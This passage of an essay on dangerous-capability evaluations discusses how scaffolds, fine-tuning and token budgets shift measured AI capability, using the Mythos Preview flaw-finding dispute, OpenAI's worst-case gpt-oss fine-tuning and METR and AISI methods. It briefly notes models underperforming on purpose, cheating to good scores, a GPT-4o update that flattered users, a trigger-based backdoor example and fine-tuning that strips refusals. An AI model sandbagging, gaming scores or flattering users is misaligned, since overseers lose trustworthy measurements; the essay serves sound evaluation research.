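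Other figures suggest that scaffolds matter less than this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score on a coding benchmark from 49.0% to 73.2%. For recent Claude and Gemini models, the developers' own scaffolds beat a public one by only 2 to 4 points. But these models were already solving about three quarters of the problems, which left little room for scaffolds to help. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The paper also cites a leaderboard on which one model's score varied by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. The small gaps between scaffolds are probably due at least partly to benchmarks that are too easy.

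*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. So if a developer retests a model with a new scaffold and gets the same overall score, the model may still have gained the ability to do the one task that worried the developer.

These studies compare scaffolds that mostly existed at the same time. None of them tested a model for a dangerous capability, released it and then measured what outsiders achieved with it a year later. They show that the choice of scaffold can change a score by anything from a few points to nearly 48, and that evaluators can't yet predict where in that range the effect will fall for a given model and task.

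### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Soon after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, security companies argued about whether older or smaller models, with suitable scaffolds, could have found the same software flaws as Mythos. If so, evaluators who had tested those models with simple prompts had underestimated them.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or inexpensive models the relevant pieces of code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, along with some context. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. When Fort later showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code, five wrongly reported a flaw at least once. Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, argues that the system around the model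 matters more than the model.

Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program, as Fort acknowledged. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this by giving five earlier models the whole file containing each of two flaws. Over eight runs per model, none identified either flaw fully and correctly. They did better when Semgrep, which also sells security software, showed them only the flawed function.

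AISLE then built a simple scanner that examines every file in a program and filters the results. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw with this scanner in three runs out of three, and that its smallest and cheapest version, GPT-5.4-nano, found it in two out of three. In Semgrep's whole-file test, GPT-5.4 had picked out the right function in only two of eight runs. The weights were presumably the same in both tests. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies scored answers differently and Fort's prompts focused on the general class of flaw that includes this one. Even with identical scoring, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. Still, this is a fairly good example of a target that moved. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.4 in March by asking it to review the file would probably have rated it unreliable at finding this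 flaw, and a few weeks later anyone could download a scanner with which it did much better.

Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and got hundreds of candidates. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported, and FreeBSD maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort published. All of AISLE's runs that weekend cost less than $100. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar repeated part of the work with two models that anyone can download. Both seemed to miss the known flaw, but a second run changed that assessment.

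*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a writer with a background in penetration testing, points out a gap in the replications. AISLE's scanner rediscovered the easier FreeBSD flaw, but Fort did not report that it had found the one in OpenBSD. In a reply to the review, Fort cited curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in which Mythos Preview had found one low-severity flaw and AISLE's full product later found six that Mythos had missed. That is evidence that the system is good, but the reply doesn't make clear how much of the result is due to the scaffold and how much to the models inside it.

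Epoch AI separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). In an experiment Anthropic ran with both models, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. No published scaffold has closed a gap of that size. Fort expects older models with proper tools to narrow the gap, but has not tested this.

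In this case, better scaffolds brought older models closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but Mythos Preview's advantage in exploiting them appears to come mainly from the model. Semgrep's later test, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), adds evidence that scaffolds affect how well models find flaws. It measured recall, the share of known flaws that a system finds, for a common type of flaw that exposes one user's data to another. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own scaffold, where it found 20 of 144 flaws, so Semgrep could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The exact factor calls for some caution because one of the scaffolds in the comparison is Semgrep's product.

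### Networks change too

A defender of the penetration testing analogy can object that networks are not fixed either. The bank adds servers, hires staff and updates its software. More importantly, its network can become easier to attack when nobody has touched it. The FreeBSD flaw existed for 17 years, and a bank with an affected server could have passed every penetration test in that time and still been open to the first attacker who learned of it. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and the same review of the Mythos dispute attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview, which provided a new way to find flaws that were already in the code.

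This is a strong objection, because an old program facing a new exploit closely resembles an old model inside a new scaffold. In both cases, what the testers examined stays the same while other people's knowledge improves. Penetration testers have dealt with this for decades by dating their reports, and their clients order new tests.

Networks and models differ only partly in who controls the changes made after a test. The bank can schedule and test new servers and software updates, but new exploits appear without its permission and often without its knowledge. Outsiders can likewise build tools around a model, and its developer may never see a private scaffold that runs on a customer's computer. But if the weights are on its own servers, the developer can still watch how people use the model, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it.

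It is also hard to draw a line between new exploits, which are said to take advantage of a weakness, and new scaffolds, which are said to add power. Before AISLE built its scanner, GPT-5.4 could already recognise the FreeBSD flaw when shown the right function. The scanner mostly helped it look in the right place and discard bad answers, so one could say that the scanner revealed a latent capability, much as an exploit reveals a latent weakness. Other additions do supply something the model lacked, such as the stored instructions in *Learning on the Job* or the robots in the chemistry example. But attackers on a network also gain power this way, since faster computers make the same password easier to guess.

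When someone publishes an exploit, the software's maintainers usually release a fix, and once the bank installs it, that exploit stops working. The bank, its suppliers and many independent researchers all want fewer weaknesses. Most of the work on a model instead makes it more capable, because its developer, paying customers and hobbyists all want it to do more. They publish scaffolds for honest reasons, but misusers can copy the scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers often combine enhancements and improve on earlier ones, so gains tend to add up. No routine fix reverses these gains, because capabilities are so hard to remove.

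Even so, this is a difference of degree for a model whose weights remain on the developer's servers. A clean penetration test and a low capability score both lose value as outsiders learn more, and in both cases someone can still respond. The capability score probably loses value faster, because many people are working to raise it and nothing regularly brings it back down. An evaluator therefore needs a larger margin or more frequent tests than a penetration tester, but has less data for setting either.

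## Whether the target is fixed: fine-tuning and later post-training

Scaffolds and tools don't change a model's weights, but further training does, so a test result may apply to a model that nobody uses any more. The nearest equivalent at the bank would be a contractor rebuilding part of the network after the testers had left. The bank would know about the work and could order it undone. Whether a developer would know about further training and could undo it depends on who holds the weights.

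### Who can change the weights

Developers often keep training a model after its release, and they can see these changes and reverse them. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that a developer can reverse an update this way only while it controls the weights.

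Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them and keeps the weights on its own servers. The developer can inspect the examples and delete the copy, but may not be able to tell from the examples what the copy will do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that customers can use such services to override a hosted model's safeguards, and that even harmless, widely used training data can weaken them.

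If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can change them. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe four kinds of people who might use a published model. Ordinary users rely on what others have made, skilled developers can do light fine-tuning on one machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to a developer's. Ordinary users benefit from the professionals' work, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version that anyone can download. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards already exist. The developer cannot see what people do with the copies or recall them. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b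 more than three million times a month from one website.

Someone who steals a model's weights can train the model further as freely as someone who downloads published weights. The developer may discover the theft, but it will not see what the thief trains the model to do and cannot undo that training. METR (2024), an independent organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, cites theft, open release and modification by a developer's own staff as reasons to measure more than what the model can do in its current form.

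### What later training added to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published rough estimates of how much a model could improve after its first large training run. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, repairs to broken servers and research questions. The tasks were moderately easy, so that agents at the time would succeed at some and fail at others. METR had not used any of the tasks to build its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point extra tokens no longer helped.

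One comparison tested different versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold. The base model, which had no post-training, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on 30% (±6 points). The gain was 26 points before rounding, about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

In the other comparison, METR kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and improved the agent around it. METR added tools and better prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, then chose the best one. These changes raised the success rate by 8 points to 38% (plus or minus 6), but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its model has had competent training for such work.

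METR gave several reasons to doubt the exact numbers. The first gain may be too large because METR's staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and had partly chosen tasks on which agents showed some success. The second may be too small because METR could train the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted example answers but did not offer reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for success). The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably done less to improve GPT-4 at dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for others to improve it.

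More recent evidence suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning can add a good deal. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained this way for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its capabilities kept improving as Reflection used more computation, "with no sign of a plateau", which suggests that Reflection stopped while more training would still have helped. This is compatible with METR's second result, which came mostly from better agents and involved little training, but it weakens the case for treating that result as a general limit. Anyone with the published weights and enough chips could presumably continue the training. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) also notes that people have sometimes brought out a model's latent capabilities long after its release.

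### A safety margin, worked through

METR wanted its estimates to inform a safety margin. Under the example protocol that METR (2024) published alongside them, evaluators measure a model's performance, add an allowance for later improvements, and compare the total with a threshold. The allowance depends on the decision being made. A company that plans to publish a model's weights, for instance, has to allow for other people's fine-tuning.

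Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of the test tasks and its developer has promised stronger protections at 50%. (The 50% is only for illustration, since METR proposed no percentage threshold.) If the developer keeps the weights and expects only better agents, it might add METR's 8 points and get 38%. But the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, if the errors in METR's two success rates are independent. A cautious evaluator would add 16 and get 46%, still under the threshold.

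Now suppose that the model has had little post-training and that the developer will publish its weights. Others might then improve it through further post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A 26-point gain would raise its score from 30% to 56%, so the developer would need stronger protections for the same test score.

A gain in percentage points on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the gain on another, since a model that already scores 90% cannot gain 26 points. METR's protocol therefore converts success rates into a time horizon. It groups tasks by how long they take a human, with each group's tasks taking about four times as long as the previous group's. It then adds the groups' average success rates to get *L*, and the horizon is 4^*L* minutes. If a model gains 8 points in each of three groups, *L* rises by 0.24 and the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.24, or about 1.4. If it gains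 26 points in each, the horizon nearly triples.

The only threshold METR was willing to state was in these units. It thought that a model with a measured horizon of less than an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if someone released it. Leading models are now far above that level. Mythos Preview, for example, completed AISI's simulated attack, which would take a human about 20 hours. An evaluator could still use the calculation today, but would need new numbers for both the margin and the threshold. METR described predictions from its 2024 gains as "very approximate".

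### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

An evaluator can also replace part of the margin with a measurement by doing some of the further training before release. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computation but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that team, they trained the model to be as capable as they could in each field.

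They compared the results with three open-weight models from other companies and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The additional training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. It also substantially raised scores on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. On a set of outside tests, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

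The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of the model did better than o3. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues mostly saw general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in earlier training.

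According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is much better evidence about an open-weight release than a test of the model as published, which would have recorded many refusals that an attacker could remove. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have fallen short of the maximum, because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also did not retrain the other companies' open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The result depends on the methods of August 2025, but people can keep training the published weights indefinitely.

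### Teaching a skill or revealing one

If a bank's testers install a back door (a hidden way into a computer system) and then use it to get in, they learn nothing about whether the bank was secure. An evaluator who trains a model on hundreds of solved problems and then finds that it can solve similar ones may have made the same mistake, because the training could have created the skill the evaluator was trying to find.

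In its analysis of elicitation, Redwood Research says that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully only when "2024" appears in its prompt. This would show that the behavior is easy to teach, but not that GPT-2 was capable of it before training. One remedy is to train the model on tasks that differ from the test tasks. But the more they differ, the less sure the evaluator can be that training has removed whatever was holding the model back, including any deliberate underperformance.

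We can't tell from test scores alone which of the two has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from its training examples. They measure the model's error on each example in bits. The error is three bits if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, and one bit if the probability is 1/2. For each training example, they take the error just before the model learns from it and subtract the average error on new examples after training. The sum of these differences is the excess description length.

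For example, suppose two models both start at 3 bits per answer and end at 0.5 after 100 examples. The first reaches 0.5 after a single example, so its total is 2.5 bits. The second improves steadily over the 100 examples, so its total is about 125 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model absorbed 50 times as much information. The first probably had the skill already and only needed to be shown which task to do.

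Experiments show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one.

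An evaluator who gets a dangerous result after very little training therefore has good reason to call the skill latent. The evidence is harder to interpret after extensive training. Donoway and colleagues developed their measure for training on example answers and say that applying it to reinforcement learning needs further work. But reinforcement learning was the main method in both OpenAI's worst-case study and Reflection's four-week run.

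Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the training method does not by itself show whether a skill is new. They say training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour more frequent that the model could already produce in practice, and creates one if it enables behaviour that the model could not produce in practice before. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers while keeping the model close to its starting point. An idealised version of this training multiplies the odds of a good answer over an ordinary one by *e*^(*g*/*β*), where *g* is the difference in reward and *β* is the strength of the pull towards the starting point. If a model gives a good answer once in 1,000 tries and *g*/*β* is 7, the odds rise about 1,100-fold, and the model now gives the good answer slightly more than half the time.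 Someone who sampled a few thousand answers from the original model would probably have seen this skill, even though it looks new after training.

Almost no one could obtain an answer that the original model gives once in a billion tries, though a state perhaps could. Li and Liu say that what counts as reachable depends partly on the computing budget. An evaluator who wants to know whether training taught a skill or revealed one the model already had must therefore specify how much computing power an attacker could use.

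One reply to the back-door objection is that, for safety, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning added the skill or revealed it. The testers' back door is irrelevant because a criminal outside the bank could not have installed it. But if attackers can train the model as the evaluator did, they will end up with the same dangerous model. On this view, an evaluator should count any result that the relevant attackers could reproduce. That includes the results of heavy fine-tuning if the model's weights are open, but only what the fine-tuning service allows if the developer keeps the model on secure servers.

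This is right as far as the danger is concerned, but it makes the result depend on the attackers' resources as much as on the model. Attackers with enough money could train a model from scratch, and a test that allowed for this would give every set of starting weights the same high score. Resources matter in a penetration test too, since a richer gang will get further into almost any bank. But the gang still has to get through that bank's defences however much it spends, whereas a rich enough attacker does not need the model being tested.

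Comparing two scores can separate the two influences. Let *A* be the score that attackers with a given budget could reach by starting from this model, and *A*₀ the score they could reach with the same budget from the best alternative already available. The difference, *A* − *A*₀, is what the release adds. It shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, since attackers who can build their own model gain little from being given one. Wallace and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison between gpt-oss and other open-weight models, and concluded that gpt-oss added little. They also warned against relying on the difference alone, because a series of releases that each add little could still push *A* to a dangerous level.

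The distinction between teaching a skill and revealing one still helps to identify who poses the threat. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, while teaching a new one takes more data and computation. If one example is enough to bring out the skill, the evaluator has to worry about the lone biology graduate, but only well-funded groups are likely to acquire a skill that takes months of training.

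### The model plus a stated amount of work

Given these difficulties, evaluators could redefine the target from the model alone to the model plus a stated amount of further work, such as "these weights and $2 million of additional training and agent-building, with the methods available in December 2026". METR's 2024 guidelines were an early version of this, meant to measure the capabilities that others could probably reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". For open weights, Tse and colleagues set the more demanding target of what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

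Under this definition, fine-tuning the model no longer changes the target, because the definition includes fine-tuning up to the stated amount. This also answers the back-door objection, since skills that the evaluators teach within the budget are part of what they set out to measure. The result can also be shown to be wrong. If one team reports a best score of 40% and another reaches 60% with the same weights, budget and methods, the first team under-elicited the model. METR recommends this kind of check. Evaluators would declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team would then try to beat their score, and someone would later compare the model's projected performance with its actual performance.

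METR also sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them, so that evaluators don't have to do all of the work themselves. If a model refuses a task or formats its answer wrongly, a little training would probably solve the problem, so the evaluators fix it or count the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, they try to correct this on practice tasks, and count the failure if they can't. METR called these recommendations informed guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

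Someone still has to choose how much work to allow, and that choice can decide the result. METR's protocol allows about a month and less than $2 million, mainly because a developer could tolerate a pause of that length and afford ten such evaluations a year. Wallace and colleagues instead started from an imagined attacker and chose a budget in the millions. The well-resourced actors that Tse and colleagues have in mind could spend far more. If Reflection's chips ran throughout the four weeks, they supplied about seven million chip-hours, which would cost about $21 million at an assumed $3 an hour. A model that stays below a threshold with METR's budget might exceed it with Reflection's. A developer that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the smaller budget, so it would be better for an outside body to choose, or at least for the choice to be based on an attacker profile published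 before the test.

The same amount of money will also buy more later. METR acknowledged that even if a large improvement is expensive today, general progress in building agents might make it much easier in future. If the cost of a given improvement halves every year, $2 million will buy in two years what costs $8 million now. More generally, if the cost halves every *h* years, evaluators who want a result to hold for *T* years have to multiply today's budget by 2^(*T*/*h*). But nobody knows *h* for dangerous capabilities, and there is little reason to expect it to stay constant.

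If the developer keeps the weights, *T* only has to last until the next test, so even a rough guess at *h* may be good enough. Published weights can be used indefinitely, so no finite budget can cover all their future use. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, which amounts to a larger margin. They also recommend releasing models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then more people could use it on hosted servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, the company could have withdrawn the model in response to a bad result.

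## How far a skill could go: ceilings for testers and for models

A stated budget and date make a result checkable, but the argument from a failed test also needs its third premise, that the evaluators came near the best the relevant attackers could do. Judging that requires knowing roughly how well those attackers could do. A score can't exceed the lowest of three ceilings. The tester's ceiling is the most evaluators can get from the model with their skill, time and money. The model's ceiling is the best it can do however well people use it. The test's ceiling is the score beyond which it has no harder tasks, so a stronger model would get the same mark. The score alone doesn't show which ceiling limited it.

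### How evaluators mix them up

In April, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack called The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen only failures, and might have concluded that the models were incapable of the attack when the token limit had caused the failures.

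Perfect scores can mislead too. AISI has a suite of narrow cyber tasks, each a self-contained exercise in finding and exploiting a weakness. It estimates that six of them would take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest 12. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Because the suite has no longer tasks, this result doesn't show that 12 hours of expert work is the most the model can manage.

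Evaluators have also mistaken a limit of particular models for a limit on what more testing could achieve. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular in March 2026, explains that many older models stopped improving early in a run because they lost track of their progress and recovered badly from mistakes. Larger budgets mostly added expense, so evaluators set modest caps and assumed that higher ones would change little. This was reasonable for those models, but AISI and Irregular found that models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

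The model's ceiling is also uneven. METR's 50% time horizon, a later version of the measure in its 2024 protocol, is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore averages over tasks that the model completes reliably and tasks that it always fails, and a dangerous task of that length could be in either group.

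### Why security testers seem to know their limits

People usually think the ceiling on a tester's skill is clearer in security, and they have some good reasons. Penetration testing is an established profession, and the non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. Testers can earn practical qualifications such as the OSCP, which gives candidates about a day to break into a set of practice machines. Investigators also publish accounts of real intrusions, so a bank can compare what its testers tried with what criminals did to similar firms.

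None of this establishes the ceiling exactly, but it helps a client recognise a poor test. A competent reviewer will notice, for example, if the testers never checked for weak staff passwords. Experience also carries over fairly well from one job to the next, because many companies run the same software and make the same mistakes.

Elicitation has much less of this. AISI calls it "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks. A prompt that worked well on one model may do little for the next. In Starace's comparison, for example, the choice of scaffold mattered far more for Claude Opus 4.7 than for GPT-5.5. An evaluator therefore can't rely on years of experience in the way a security tester can.

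AISI responded by standardising what it could. Over two months, its Science of Evaluations team introduced a checklist as a common protocol for elicitation experiments across the institute. Some items are ordinary scientific practice, such as choosing a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping test answers out of the training data. Researchers also report the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. Other items cover the craft of elicitation, including how to write prompts, build scaffolds and fix glaring failures. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate them.

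A shared record of failures could eventually give evaluators something like the accumulated experience of security testers. The checklist also tells evaluators to exhaust the prompting techniques that might improve performance, but they can only try techniques that people have already thought of.

### METR's rule for when to stop

METR's 2024 guidelines avoid this difficulty by specifying when evaluators may stop, without requiring them to estimate how close they are to the ceiling. Under the guidelines, evaluators divide the tasks into a practice set and a held-out set. They give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, put it in the best scaffold they have, and run it on the practice tasks. Then they review the failures and sort them into three groups.

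Spurious failures have nothing to do with the model's ability, and a fix for one task works for nearly all the others. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent may submit its answer without checking it, even with plenty of tokens left. METR suggests that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot such habitual failures, and that the errors should mostly go in one direction. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of its tasks has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions may just be poor at judging difficulty.

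Real failures have no obvious fix. For instance, the model may struggle to use something it read much earlier. Trade-offs are failures that evaluators could easily fix on one task, but the fix might cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes a long task, but if the evaluators tell it to hurry, it may make careless mistakes on other tasks.

Spurious failures never count against the model, even on the held-out tasks, but real failures that remain after practice do. Evaluators can either fix trade-offs wherever they occur, or work on them only during practice and count any that remain against the model.

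Practice ends when the evaluators have dealt with the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they may stop after addressing the five largest causes. They then run the held-out tasks and write down why each imperfect run fell short, and an outsider can check their explanations against the transcripts. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to make a large improvement.

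METR added safeguards against a team that wants a low score. When evaluators use their discretion to exclude or repeat runs, they may not do so in a way that lowers the total. Poor results on easy tasks suggest the elicitation was inadequate, and a practice score far above the held-out score suggests the team tuned its agent too closely to the practice tasks. The team should also try the whole procedure on a well-known model and check whether the score looks reasonable.

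The rule's main strength is that an outsider can check whether a team followed it. It is much less useful for judging how far the team was from the ceiling. Suppose a long task has eight obstacles in a row, each enough to stop the agent. If the evaluators remove five, the agent gets further but still fails, so its score doesn't change. The evaluators could stop there, even though three more fixes would produce a success. Counting completed steps, as AISI does for The Last Ones, would at least show the progress. The closing declaration doesn't show how far the team was from the ceiling either, because it depends on what the evaluators know, and an inexperienced team could sign it honestly.

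METR had not tried the full method and had not confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure were natural groups or would behave as it expected.

METR's current practice follows the outline of its 2024 method. Staff start with a small practice set, which they use to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger held-out set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Finally, they look for runs in which the model cheated its way to a good score, and check whether it had enough tokens. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR's public description of it includes neither the rule about the five largest causes nor a closing declaration, so those parts of the 2024 method seem to remain untested. METR publishes these results partly to compare models over time. Consistent effort may matter more than maximum effort for that purpose,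 but it isn't enough for a developer that wants to rule out a danger.

### Whether scores level off as budgets grow

If scores stopped rising as evaluators allowed more tokens or turns, that would be some evidence of a ceiling. AISI and Irregular looked for this in their study of older and newer models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, AISI's scaffold also condensed the history of each run so that the model could use the larger token limit.

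About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models kept gaining at the higher budgets, while older ones gained less. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the overall success rate. To illustrate the danger, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at roughly 650 million tokens.

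The trend must level off eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Before then, evaluators see no natural place to stop, and their costs keep rising, though a single attempt has so far cost little. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. Evaluation gets expensive because evaluators repeat many tasks many times, which an attacker with one goal may not need to do.

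*More compute, more capability* extended the work to other subjects:

| Test | Change in budget per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, leading models | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 80% time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| The same tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 80% time horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Software tasks (TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | Performance rises by about 25% |
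| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics and academic questions) | 1 million to 5 million tokens | Performance rises by about 22% |
| HealthBench (healthcare) | Beyond each model's usual budget | No further gain |

Cyber horizons rise so steeply partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as human completion time to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The cap also affects estimates of progress. Using tests capped at 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a 50-million-token cap.

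Scores do sometimes level off, as they do on HealthBench. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. If that is right, the absence of a plateau in cybersecurity is weak evidence about whether scores would level off in biology, where an agent usually can't test its advice.

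Scores can also level off where feedback is good. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers have competed since 2024. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 found an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, and that even the best agents stopped being better value than people at about $3,300. The volunteers had already made 78 improvements, so good new ideas were probably scarce. The estimate of human costs is also very uncertain.

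Even a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its ceiling, because the scaffold may be limiting it. AISI could not precisely separate the model's limits from the scaffold's, although older and newer models used the same type of scaffold and only the newer ones kept improving strongly. On the simulated networks, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

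AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until the hardest task a model can solve stops getting harder. Irregular has proposed watching the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce no successes, ten at $10 produce two, and ten at $60 produce three. The cost per success is undefined at $2, $50 at $10, and $200 at $60, so the $10 budget is the most economical. This measure is useful for estimating what a thrifty attacker would spend. But it is a poor guide to the ceiling, because an attacker who needs a single success on a task that is impossible at $10 will spend more per attempt.

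### Tests that current models have outgrown

AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens limits what testers can elicit and makes models look weaker than they are. It keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time, and because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate time horizons. For example, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

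Six solved tasks are weak evidence in any case. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that the model can solve at least 61% of such tasks (0.05^(1/6)). The result doesn't measure how the model would do on tasks that take an expert 24 hours.

METR has the same problem with its software tasks. It assumes, roughly, that a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Failures on long tasks limit how large *h* can be. But if a model succeeds on every task, a larger *h* always fits the data better, so the test can only put a lower limit on the horizon.

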